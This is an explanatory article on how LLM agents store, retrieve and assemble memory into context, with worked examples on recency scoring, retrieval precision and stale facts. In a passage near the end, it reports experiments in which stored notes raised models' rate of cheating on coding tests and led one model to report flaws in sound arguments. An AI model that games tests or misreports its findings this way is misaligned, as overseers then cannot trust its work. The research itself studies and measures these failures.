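# Memory, retrieval and context construction in LLM agents: how stored information affects performance

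## How an LLM agent gets the information it acts on

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a text and produces an action, such as a command to search a database. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces its next action. Coding assistants and customer-service agents both work this way.

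An agent's behaviour at each step depends on the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the text the model is given. The weights are the same for every customer and do not normally change with use. For an agent to act on something that came up last week, software must have stored that information and must put it back into the text at the right time. An agent's memory therefore has two parts: a memory store, which holds information outside the weights, and context construction, which selects and arranges the text the model reads at each step.

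A shop uses an LLM agent to answer customers' messages. On 2 March a customer writes, "My address is 14 Mill Lane." On 9 March she asks about a refund. On 16 March she mentions that "we've just moved to 9 Harbour Street". On 23 March she asks for another box of coffee filters but gives no address. A clerk who had read all four messages would send the filters to Harbour Street. Whether the agent does the same depends on which of those messages, or what remains of them, the model reads on 23 March.

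### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

Before a model reads text, software converts it into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A token usually stands for a short word or a piece of a longer one. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) estimates that an average chat message is about 50 tokens, or 250 characters.

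The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* gives a window of a million tokens for its recent Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. The first version of GPT-4 had room for about 8,000 tokens, which Packer and colleagues put at 140 messages. At that rate, a million tokens would hold nearly 20,000 messages. The window must also hold the standing instructions, tool descriptions, documents, tool results, and the model's own reasoning and reply. Anthropic's servers reject a request if the input alone is too long, and a reply that reaches the limit is cut off.

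Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, runs the loop. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call, and there may be hundreds of tool calls before then.

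The model keeps nothing between these calls. Codex re-sends the entire conversation with every request, so the total amount of data it sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. Some services store the conversation on the server instead. Caching keeps the computation manageable, because the server can reuse earlier work when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the last one. Codex therefore puts fixed material first and changing material last, and it avoids editing anything it has already sent. If the user switches to another working folder halfway through, Codex appends a message with the new folder and leaves the old message where it was. The context then contains both folders, and the model has to infer that the later one is current. This is the same problem as the customer's change of address, but it occurs here without a memory store.

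### Writing, managing and reading

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the agent's choice of action as

aₜ ~ π(I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ).

Here π is the model, I the standing instructions, oₜ what the agent has just observed, M the whole memory store and mₜ the part of M that reaches the context at step t. If the shop's store contains Harbour Street on 23 March but mₜ does not, the model has no more access to it than if nobody had saved it.

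The store itself changes as the agent works. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, adds a second equation for this:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ).

The next state of the store depends on its present state, the input xₜ, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any signal rₜ of success or failure. The function U covers both writing and managing. Writing turns an event into a stored item, which requires a choice about what to save. The software could save the whole message of 16 March, save only "customer's address is 9 Harbour Street", or classify the message as small talk and save nothing. Managing means merging duplicates, settling contradictions, summarising and deleting. Reading is the Retrieve step. Du points out that writing, managing and reading form a feedback loop, because what the agent reads affects its actions, and those actions become material for the next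 write. A bad write can therefore harm the agent's performance for a long time.

This cycle distinguishes memory from long context windows and search indexes, which people often confuse with it. A long context window lets a model take in more text at once, and a search index lets it find stored text. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Remember* that a system can have both and still lack reliable long-term memory, because neither determines what to store, when to update or delete it, or how to resolve conflicts.

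A fixed rule, such as "delete records older than d days", often makes those decisions. Such rules are easy to debug, but they ignore content. With a two-week limit, the shop's store would hold only the right address on 23 March and no address by mid-April. Many newer systems give the model tools for saving and searching and let it decide when to use them. Du reviews some work on training a model by trial and error to store, update, summarise and discard information. This training can produce strategies that nobody programmed, such as summarising before the context window is full, but it is expensive.

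### Assembling the context

When Codex starts a conversation, the model receives a system message from OpenAI's server, then the tool descriptions, then the general instructions for the agent. According to Bolin, it next receives the permissions for running commands, any instructions from the developer or user (more specific ones later), a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message also has a role that determines its priority. System messages rank highest, followed by the developer's, the user's, and the model's own earlier output. As the agent works, it appends its tool calls and their results to the end.

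The fixed parts of the context are usually small, and the history and tool results fill most of the window. In Anthropic's illustrative session of its coding agent, Claude Code, the system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the agent's saved notes 680 and the description of the environment 280. A builder also has to leave room for the answer. A Claude model with a million-token window can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, and reserving all of that leaves 872,000 for everything else.

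Models use a long context less accurately than a short one, so Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that will get the job done. Developers clear out old tool results, shorten the history (compaction) and limit how much each source can add. For example, Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes file at the start of a session, whichever comes first. The rest stays stored, but the model won't see it unless something prompts the agent to open the file.

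### Retrieval, step by step

When an agent's stored information outgrows its share of the context window, the agent needs a way to select the relevant items. The standard methods come from research on answering questions from documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Nearly all similar methods are now called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

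The first step is to cut the text into chunks. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Agents' histories are harder to split well. Single-sentence chunks can match a query exactly, but they separate related events. Using whole sessions as chunks keeps those events together but surrounds the one useful line with irrelevant text. If the customer had named Harbour Street in one message and written "number 9, by the way" in the next, a store with one chunk per message would split the address across two chunks.

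Next, the system scores every chunk against a query. The older method counts the words they share. BM25, the usual formula, gives more weight to rare words, gives less and less credit for repetition and discounts long chunks. It works well for names, order numbers and error codes, but it predictably misses relevant chunks that don't share words with the query. A search for "address" finds the message of 2 March but not the one of 16 March, which does not contain the word.

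Embeddings are meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model whose training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar lists. The common measure of likeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where a·b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query "customer's delivery address" becomes (2, 3, 6), the Mill Lane message (3, 2, 6), the Harbour Street message (6, 3, 2) and the refund message (3, −6, 2). Each arrow has length 7, so the scores are 48/49, 33/49 and 0, or about 0.98, 0.67 and 0. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a real hazard. Both address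 messages beat the refund, as they should, and the outdated one comes first because its wording is closer to the query. Nothing in the formula refers to time.

Neither kind of scoring is better on every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with BM25, the share of exactly correct answers on a set of ordinary search questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a fact-checking task, BM25 did slightly better, 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because the claims contained many names. Many agent memories now combine the two and add filters on date or type.

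The system then keeps the k best chunks, a step known as top-k selection. Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10. In the toy example, k = 1 returns only Mill Lane, while k = 2 returns both addresses, which is better only if the model can identify the current one. Some systems add a reranker, a model that processes the query and one chunk together and scores the pair. It detects things that a comparison of two ready-made lists will miss, but it must run separately for every pair, so it is used only on a shortlist. Reranking is optional. On most of the question sets, the original RAG system beat a rival that used a reranker, though it had none itself.

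All of this depends on a sensible query. The customer's message on 23 March is about coffee filters, so searching with it would probably return her last order of filters rather than her address. Du considers this an underrated problem and lists the usual remedies, such as having a model rewrite the message as a search ("current delivery address of this customer") or running several searches and merging the results.

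The agent can also do the searching itself. Anthropic describes a shift towards "just in time" retrieval, in which the context starts with little more than file names or links and the model fetches what it needs with tools such as glob, which matches file names, and grep, which matches text inside files. The agent reads the files as they are now, so there is no index to fall out of date, and it can use what it finds to decide where to look next. However, this is slower and relies on the model to keep looking. For example, an agent that searches for "address" and finds 14 Mill Lane may stop there and miss a note saying that the person has moved.

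Lewis and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows an advantage of storing facts outside a model's weights. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one model who held them, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. With the matching copy, the model got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the wrong copy, it scored 12% or less. Replacing the index had updated the system without retraining. However, they replaced the entire index, whereas an agent's store usually grows one message at a time and keeps outdated facts alongside new ones.

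### Generative Agents and MemGPT

Two systems from 2023 carried these ideas over to agents. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a "memory stream", a running list of everything the character had seen and done. To choose what went into the prompt, they scored every memory as

score = recency + importance + relevance.

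Relevance is the cosine similarity just described. Importance is a rating the model gives each new memory, from 1 (such as brushing teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour since the character last retrieved the memory. The software scales all three to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories. The model also periodically writes "reflections", which are general conclusions stored in the stream with pointers to the memories they are based on. This scoring formula was a first attempt, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that most retrieval-based memory systems still use it.

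Recency only partly solves the address problem, because a message's recency score decays from the time it was last retrieved. On 23 March the Harbour Street message is 168 hours old and scores about 0.43 before scaling. The Mill Lane message is three weeks old and would score 0.08 if it had not been retrieved since it was stored. But the news of the move on 16 March probably retrieved the message with the old address. If it did, both messages score 0.43, and every later search that returns both resets them to the same score.

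Packer and colleagues instead based MemGPT on operating systems, which make a computer seem to have more memory than it does by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT moves data between the context window and a database in the same way. The window has three parts: fixed instructions, a block of "working context" for key facts, and a queue of recent messages that starts with a summary of older ones. When the window is, say, 70% full, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. At 100%, it removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and updates the summary to cover them. The originals stay in the database, where the model can search them a page at a time. The model makes all edits to the working context through function calls, including replacing facts that have changed. GPT-4 answered 92.5% of questions about earlier chats correctly with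 MemGPT, compared with 32.1% with only a summary. MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

### The main designs, and what each shows the model

Most agent memories take one of the following forms or combine several. The forms differ in how precisely they record a fact, how likely the fact is to stay correct when the world changes, how easily the agent can find it, and whether anyone can check it.

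| Design | What the model reads on 23 March, besides the new request |
|---|---|
| Full replay | Every earlier message in order, with Mill Lane first and Harbour Street later |
| Retrieval store | The few most similar messages: either address, or both, or an old order for filters |
| Rolling summary | "Regular customer, had a refund, moved house in March", with or without the street |
| Structured fact store | "Delivery address: 9 Harbour Street" |
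| Graph with time stamps | "Lives at 9 Harbour Street, from 16 March", with Mill Lane available as history |
| Plain files | A customer file with whatever lines the agent last left in it |
| Hybrid | A short profile, the latest messages and a search tool for the full record |

Full replay keeps every message, so the model has to work out which address is current. That is easy with four short sessions, and today's context windows can hold years of ordinary correspondence, but every call is charged for the whole history. Some chat products drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. Here that would happen to remove the older address, Mill Lane, first, but it would eventually remove Harbour Street too.

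A plain retrieval store is normally append-only, so when an address changes, it adds the new one and keeps the old one. The system then has to work out which address is current when it reads them. Some designs choose this approach deliberately. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions one called APEX-MEM, which keeps every record and resolves changes when a query arrives.

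A rolling summary replaces old messages with a shorter text, then repeatedly summarises that text together with newer messages. Each pass can lose a detail that came up only once. In Du's example, an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. A customer's new house number could be lost in the same way, leaving only "The customer has moved", which is not enough to deliver a parcel.

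A structured store keeps facts in named fields, as a customer database does, and replaces the old value when it receives a new one (update-on-write). When a new fact has the same subject and predicate as an old one, *SodaMem* (2026) marks the old fact as superseded, ends its period of validity and excludes it from retrieval. It also links each fact to the passage it came from. This design gives the model the cleanest text of any described here, a single line with one address. However, the software can misfile a fact when storing it, because it has to recognise "we've just moved" as a statement about the delivery address. If it files Harbour Street under "home" while Mill Lane is under "delivery", it detects no conflict and keeps Mill Lane as the delivery address.

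Graph stores link people, places and events, and the more careful ones date the links, but a single date doesn't show how long a fact was true. *Time and Space* (2026) points out that the timestamp in Generative Agents belongs to the memory and is not "a validity interval for a fact". It shows when the customer mentioned Mill Lane, but not when she stopped living there. Several systems therefore record both valid time, when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time, when the store recorded it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes how Graphiti marks an old fact as no longer valid instead of overwriting it. Suppose the customer had moved on 14 March and told the shop on the 16th. A parcel that went to Mill Lane on the 15th went to the wrong house, but the two times together show that the agent could not have known. This requires accurate valid times. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal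 Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the valid time is typically just the time of the conversation, which would date the move two days late.

Plain files are the simplest store to inspect. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives a model a folder and commands to view, create, edit and delete files in it, along with an automatic instruction to check the folder before doing anything else. In the documentation's example of an edit, the model changes a favourite colour from blue to green. The edit command fails unless the old text appears exactly once, so the agent has to read the file before it can correct it. If the agent adds a new line instead of editing the old one, the file ends up with two favourite colours. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that when two instructions in their files contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily", and the same seems likely for contradictory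 facts.

Du calls hybrids the norm in production. MemGPT, for example, combines a working context, a summary and a searchable database. Claude Code loads instruction files and an index of its notes at the start, and opens the rest as needed. For the shop, a hybrid might combine an always-loaded profile containing the current address, the last few messages, and a search tool for the complete record. The profile can still be wrong, but the record keeps the customer's message of 16 March word for word, and the agent can look it up before the parcel goes out.

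## Four qualities of stored information and the conflicts among them

*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) divides memory quality into precision, durability, retrievability and verifiability. The designs just compared differ in these four respects.

Gu's subject is the whole agent. The paper uses "harness" for all the software around the model, and argues that once models are capable enough, performance on long tasks depends heavily on the harness. The framework is

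P_H = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G).

P_H is the agent's performance over a stretch of work of length H. R stands for the model's reasoning, M for memory, C for context construction, S for the choice of tools and helper agents, O for the loop that runs everything, and G for verification and governance, meaning checks and permissions. A better model mainly improves R. Gu then splits two of the factors further:

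M = (precision, durability, retrievability, verifiability)

C = (relevance, compactness, traceability, refresh policy).

On this account, a good context is relevant to the current task, contains no more than the task needs, lets someone trace each item to its source, and stays up to date.

Gu calls the equation "a conceptual organization rather than a quantitative model". Φ has no closed form, so the equation can't be used to calculate an agent's performance, and the factors overlap. Reasoning and context are especially hard to separate, because a strong model can make up for a messy context and a tidy context can help a weak model. Gu claims only that engineers can change an agent's behaviour through each factor while keeping the same model. Gu compares the designs of three agents, including Gu's own CheetahClaws, but does not rank them. The framework is useful for deciding what to look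 at, but it can't show how much each factor matters.

Precision, durability and verifiability give an agent reasons to trust a note, but retrievability doesn't, because being easy to find doesn't make a note more accurate. In the earlier calculation, the outdated Mill Lane message ranked first in the search. Gu describes retrievability as a precondition for making use of trust with an acceptable amount of effort.

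Gu gives the example of a coding agent's note that "the data loader is defined in utils/loader.py". The note is correct until a programmer reorganises the code. A search by meaning still ranks it highly afterwards because its wording hasn't changed, and so does any system that favours notes the agent has used often. The agent may then call a function that no longer exists or reintroduce a fixed bug. Gu calls this "stale-but-confident" memory and proposes assessing a note's reliability when the agent retrieves it. The ranking should penalise notes that nobody has checked for a long time, and the agent should treat each retrieved note as a hypothesis until it has looked at the live files.

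Each quality can fail while the others hold, as some invented notes from the coffee shop's store show.

| Quality that fails | Note in the store | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | "Leave her parcels with the neighbour" | She asked for this once, for a week when she was away |
| Durability | "Delivery address: 14 Mill Lane" | She has moved |
| Retrievability | "We've just moved to 9 Harbour Street" | A keyword search for "address" misses it |
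| Verifiability | "Prefers evening delivery" | Nobody can tell whether she wrote this or the model guessed it |

### Precision

A precise note states what holds and in what circumstances. (Retrieval precision is something else: the share of fetched notes that are relevant.) The typical failure is over-generalisation, which Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define formally. Let H be the history behind a note m. They write sc(H) for the situations in which that history justifies the lesson, and sc(m) for the situations the note covers. The note is too broad if

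sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

that is, if it covers at least one situation that the history does not. The customer's request justified leaving one week's parcel with the neighbour, and the note covers every parcel she will ever order.

An agent can also over-generalise when it reads. The note might keep the words "while she is away this week", and the agent might still follow it in May. Better note-writing prevents conditions from being lost but does little to stop an agent from ignoring those that were kept. Liang and colleagues calculate the harm caused by losing a condition, for an agent that follows its notes exactly. If an action is right only in circumstances c₀ and harmful elsewhere, a note that includes c₀ causes no harm, while one that omits it causes harm in a share P(x ≠ c₀) of later cases. If the customer is away for one parcel in ten, that share is 90%.

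One way to measure precision is to compare the note with what the user said. Liang and colleagues had agents carry out small coding chores for a simulated user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The researchers then used a rubric to rate how much permission the instruction gave and how much the agent's note recorded, on five levels from one action on one occasion to irreversible actions affecting other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. But the ratings did not consistently predict how often agents with those notes acted unsafely, so auditing the wording is not enough.

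Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measure behaviour instead. They run an agent with and without a stored lesson u and calculate the average change in its score on a group of tasks C:

Δ_C(u) = (1/|C|) Σ [J(Θ ⊕ u, x) − J(Θ, x)], summed over the tasks x in C.

Here J is the score, Θ is the original agent, and Θ ⊕ u is the same agent with the lesson added. They do this for tasks close to the original, similar tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that look similar but where it should not apply, and old tasks the agent could already do. A precise lesson raises the score where it should help without lowering it elsewhere. The test also detects notes tied so closely to particular objects or procedures that they are little use for anything else, a failure that *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) calls over-specialisation.

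### Durability

A durable item stays true as the world changes and stays intact as software updates the store. The data-loader note failed because the world changed. An item can also fail because an update damages it, as when a summary drops the customer's house number even though her address hasn't changed.

A note can also become false even though the thing it describes has not changed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent checks a software library, grouse v2, and records that the library passed. The library depends on a component signed with a certain key. Twenty-two sessions later the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The revocation made the record false, but the user's message about the key did not mention the library. An agent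 that stored its memories as separate facts published grouse v2.

Making a stored statement more precise can also make it more durable. "She lives at 9 Harbour Street" becomes false when she moves again, but "On 16 March she wrote that she had moved to 9 Harbour Street" remains true. The dated version is safer to store, though the agent still has to decide whether it is a good guide to where she lives now.

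*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes measuring durability as the fraction of a memory's initial benefit that remains later. The initial gain, Δ⁰, is how much better an agent performs with the memory than without it. The tester measures the gain again after a delay d and m other updates, and the retained gain is Δ(d, m)/Δ⁰. Suppose an agent with memory sends 90% of parcels to the right address and one without it sends 50%. After a month and 500 messages, the figures are 70% and 50%. The gain has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20, so the retained gain is one half. The ratio is meaningful only if there was an initial gain, and it distinguishes an agent that forgot from one that never learned.

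That ratio is less informative when the right answer changes, because an agent that keeps an old address is retaining the wrong thing. For those cases the paper lists how long the agent takes to detect a change, how many steps it takes to recover, how long it keeps making the old mistake, and any damage to things that did not change. If the shop learns of the move on 16 March but keeps sending parcels to Mill Lane until 6 April, the mistake lasts three weeks.

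### Retrievability

Retrievability is how reliably and efficiently the right item reaches the context. It can fail gradually. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* describes "functional forgetting", in which an old note is still stored but newer ones push it down the search results until the agent no longer retrieves it.

The usual measures for a single search are retrieval precision and recall, the share of relevant notes that the search finds. Document search research also has a measure for individual items. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) describes a score, introduced by Azzopardi and Vinay, that counts how often a document appears among the top c results across a large set of queries. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, then shows how unevenly these appearances are spread across documents. It is 0 if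 every document appears equally often and 1 if a single document accounts for all appearances.

*Findability* (2023) counts only the queries for which a document is relevant, which seems better for an agent's memory. A note about a customer's nut allergy should appear whenever she orders food, but not in most other searches. The older measure would give this note a low score and a vague note that matches everything a high one. Neither measure includes the tokens and time a search uses, so a tester has to record those separately.

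### Verifiability

When an agent acts on a stored fact, it in effect claims that the fact is still true and has a legitimate origin. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) therefore defines verifiability as whether anyone can independently check a memory's provenance and continued validity. The Mill Lane note has a sound provenance, because the customer did write that address on 2 March, but the address is no longer valid. Gu pairs poor verifiability with pollution, in which unreliable material mixes with the rest of the store. Without a source, the agent can't tell whether "Prefers evening delivery" came from the customer, a wrong guess or another customer's file.

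The share of notes with a working link to a source is a simple measure, but it overstates how well sources support the notes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes a source that an agent cites from a source that supports the claim, because a passage can be on the right subject without supporting what the agent wrote. The share of notes whose sources support them is a better measure, but someone has to read the sources to calculate it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a partial safeguard that ties an answer's citations to items the system opened. This should prevent citations of unread notes, though the system can still misread a note it has opened.

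When a conclusion depends on other facts, a tester can count how many of the supporting links the store contains. Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, recorded 99.8% of the true links when the user stated them in the same session as the check. This is an easy case because the model had all the information available when it wrote the record.

### Would better models or training make the framework unnecessary?

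Gu argues that stronger models will still need a system around them to govern what information they receive and what they may do. Gu is replying to the objection that such models will eventually manage their own context, memory and checks. Gu agrees that they will make fewer mistakes, but counts stale memory, missing provenance and over-broad permissions as failures of the surrounding system.

Wang and colleagues give a stronger argument for part of this. Imagine two stores that are identical except that one contains a record of the revoked key. If a search returns the same notes from both, and none of them concerns the key, the model will make the same decision in both cases, or choose between decisions with the same probabilities, however intelligent it is. It therefore risks either publishing when that is unsafe or holding back when there is no need. It can avoid this only by checking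 the library again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary. Larger context windows reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Wang and colleagues let the model read the entire store, an agent with a plain fact memory still published 25% of the libraries and other objects whose support had failed elsewhere.

In one experiment on misapplied notes, stronger models were not consistently more or less likely to be misled. Liang and colleagues gave agents notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests, then set them coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but raised that of the weaker Sonnet 4.6 by only 4 percentage points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model they tested, rose only from 18% to 19%. However, notes from users who wanted tougher criticism led Fable 5 to report flaws in 54% of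 sound arguments. Stronger models may solve some of these problems, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to solve all of them at once.

The other objection is that developers will train agents end to end and so will not need separate modules for memory and checking. Gu accepts that such training may improve coordination, but replies that deployed agents handle private files and passwords, and their owners need to control permissions, trace decisions and undo mistakes. An agent trained end to end would still have to act through those controls. This argument is convincing for permissions, but for memory it depends on where the information is stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* points out that once training spreads an experience across a model's weights, its scope is hard to determine, and tracing or deleting it is much harder than with a separate record. A model trained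 to manage an external store would avoid much of that difficulty, and Gu's reply does not rule out such a design.

### Other ways to divide the problem

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* divides memory into stages. The system must preserve a record, bring it into the context (access) and use it in its reasoning (utilisation), and the result must improve what the agent does (behavioural effect). The paper's "weakest-gate hypothesis" is that the least reliable stage limits the benefit. Suppose a store preserves 99% of useful notes, 60% of those reach the context when needed, and the model uses 90% of the ones it sees. The agent then uses 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 53%, of the useful notes. Perfect storage would raise this to 54%, while increasing access to 80% would raise it to 71%. A larger store can lower the share if the extra notes crowd out the useful ones.

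This division is better than Gu's for finding out why a stored fact did not help, because Gu's memory factor ends when the note reaches the context and leaves its use to the reasoning and context factors. The stages are less helpful with the note about the neighbour. An agent can preserve, fetch and use that note, and the parcel still goes to the wrong house. The harm appears at the last stage, but explaining it requires the idea of precision.

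*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) separates retention, authorisation, integrity and truth. It describes a memory system that signs every change cryptographically, so that an auditor can see whether an authorised part of the system made the change and whether anyone has tampered with the record since. The signatures support the first three properties, but they don't show that a record is true, because "a false claim can be correctly signed", as Saidi writes. If the shop's agent mishears Harbour Street as Arbour Street, it can correctly sign the mistake and preserve it unchanged. Gu's "verifiability" covers both the assurance that a record is authentic and the assurance that it is true, so a builder could easily supply the signature and believe that the address had been checked.

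### What researchers study least

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and recorded which stages of a memory's life each work covered. A work could count under several stages. Retrieval appeared in 269 works and writing in 200, but only 88 covered auditing how information was used, 87 covered validating it before the agent relies on it, and 66 covered forgetting. Rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record, was the rarest and appeared in 27. None of the works reported how often rollback succeeded or what resources it took.

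In Gu's terms, retrievability gets far more attention than verifiability. Ding and colleagues present their counts as estimates for the works they coded, and a second coder's stage labels agreed with theirs at a rate of 0.82. Their counts probably understate the imbalance, because they deliberately searched for work on governance and recovery. But the gap is narrowing, as the share of works on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in the part of 2026 they covered.

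They also coded six properties of stored information. The rarest, appearing in 72 works, was authority, meaning who permitted an item to influence an action. Authority is not one of Gu's four qualities of memory. Suppose the neighbour asks the shop to send the customer's parcels to his house. The record of his message could be precise, current, easy to find and easy to check, but he would still have no right to redirect her parcels. Gu reasonably assigns permissions to governance, but this means a store can do well on all four qualities and still be unsafe to act on.

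### General lessons against exact scope

A general lesson applies to more situations than an exact record, including more where it can be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that lessons agents wrote after a task often helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks just beyond those they suited. Broad, vague lessons did the most harm. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* gives an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for simple science tasks. An agent's memory contained advice to use a lighter, fire source or oven to change the state of a substance, although some of those tasks require freezing.

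Some of this conflict comes from carelessly written lessons. When Tang and colleagues narrowed the scope of harmful lessons, many of them kept their benefits and did less damage. Their proposed system tests a lesson before storing it. The lesson must produce a minimum gain on the tasks it is meant for, fail on no more than a set share of tasks designed to expose over-generalisation, and do little damage to the agent's existing abilities. If the failures are confined to one identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the lesson once and tests it again.

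The method needs tasks that software can mark automatically, so it suits coding much better than customer service, where the shop has no test deliveries for checking a lesson about the neighbour. A single episode also rarely shows which details matter. The customer may have wanted the neighbour to take the parcel because she was away, because it was heavy, or because she always prefers it. Keeping her original message with the lesson at least makes it possible to correct the lesson later, which is why *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* recommends linking general lessons to the episodes behind them.

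### Keeping history against current truth

If a store replaces Mill Lane with Harbour Street, it loses the record that explains where earlier parcels went, and a mistaken replacement is hard to undo. Keeping both addresses avoids these problems, but the agent may then use the wrong one.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* reduces the conflict by separating whether a claim is still true from whether its record is still available. Graphiti does this when it marks an old address as no longer valid but keeps it on record.

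MutMem goes further and never deletes individual memories. It links corrections to the versions they replace, and it also adjusts how readily a search returns each memory, according to how things turned out when the agent used it. Each good outcome counts +1 and each bad one −1. With j the hyperbolic tangent of the total, which keeps it between −1 and 1, the new weight is

w′ = w · exp(0.2 j),

within limits of 0.1 and 3. Starting from a weight of 1, one bad outcome lowers a memory to about 0.86, and it takes about twelve in a row to reach the minimum. Age has no effect. That protects old facts that are still right, but if nobody records a correction, the shop could misdirect a good many parcels before the old address sank.

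Keeping everything also conflicts with a person's wish to have something deleted. The only deletion in MutMem is a signed purge of an entire store, so a customer can't have just one old address deleted. Stores that do allow deletion often do it incompletely. Ding and colleagues found that forgetting usually changes one copy or index, while summaries and other records derived from the original remain.

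### Broad retrieval against clutter

Suppose a memory store has 1,000 notes, and 4 of them are relevant to the question of where to send the coffee filters. A search that fetches 5 notes finds 3 of the 4, while one that fetches 20 finds all 4.

| Notes fetched | Relevant notes found | Recall | Retrieval precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 4/4 = 100% | 4/20 = 20% |

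The 15 extra notes include one more relevant item and 14 irrelevant ones. F1, a common measure that takes the harmonic mean of retrieval precision and recall, falls from 0.67 to 0.33, so the smaller search scores twice as high. But F1 counts all relevant notes equally. If the first three are old orders sent to Mill Lane and the fourth is the message about the move, the three relevant notes from the smaller search all give the wrong address, and its 75% recall doesn't help the model find the current one.

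The larger search adds only 750 tokens if each note is 50 tokens long, which hardly matters in a modern context window. If each item is a whole session of 2,000 tokens, the search adds 30,000, and the irrelevant sessions may distract the model. A reranker could ease the conflict by keeping the best 5 of the 20 notes. If those 5 included all 4 relevant notes, recall would stay at 100% and retrieval precision would rise to 80%.

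How much an agent gains from reading more also depends on what is in the store. In a test on questions about long conversations, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* reports that raising the reading allowance from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the answers' F1 score by 0.89 points when the store held an eighth of the history and by 3.82 points when it held the full history.

### Checking against cost and delay

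Memory saves an agent little work if the agent checks every memory before using it. Wang and colleagues' agent had to choose whether to check its stored results each time it was asked to publish a library. Their system records what each result depends on and withdraws the result when any of those supports fails. With this system, the agent needed 37% fewer checks than one that checked everything, and it published only 0.3% of the objects whose support had failed elsewhere. Discarding every stored result whenever anything failed was equally safe but took 32% more checks than the selective method.

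The saving depends on work done when the agent writes the record. When the user mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the check, the system missed more of them, and the rate of unsafe publication rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. More detailed provenance would help, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that it also requires more storage, more complicated logging and more labelling, and increases the exposure of private information. A shop that keeps the full message behind every fact can check its facts more easily, but a stolen file would reveal more private information.

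Some checks take almost no time. MutMem typically takes about 5 milliseconds to sign and record a change, but this confirms only who made the change. To find out whether a customer still lives at an address, the agent has to ask her, which gives her a message to answer and may delay the parcel by a day. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the address is to be wrong and how much a lost parcel would cost.

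## What mathematical theory says about the limits of memory

A model that reads the same text after two different pasts will treat both alike, even when they call for different actions, as Wang and colleagues' example of the revoked key showed. Several mathematical results about memory start from this observation and quantify it. They hold however capable the model is, provided that the memory meets their assumptions, so they can be disputed mainly on those assumptions.

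### When two pasts can share a memory slot

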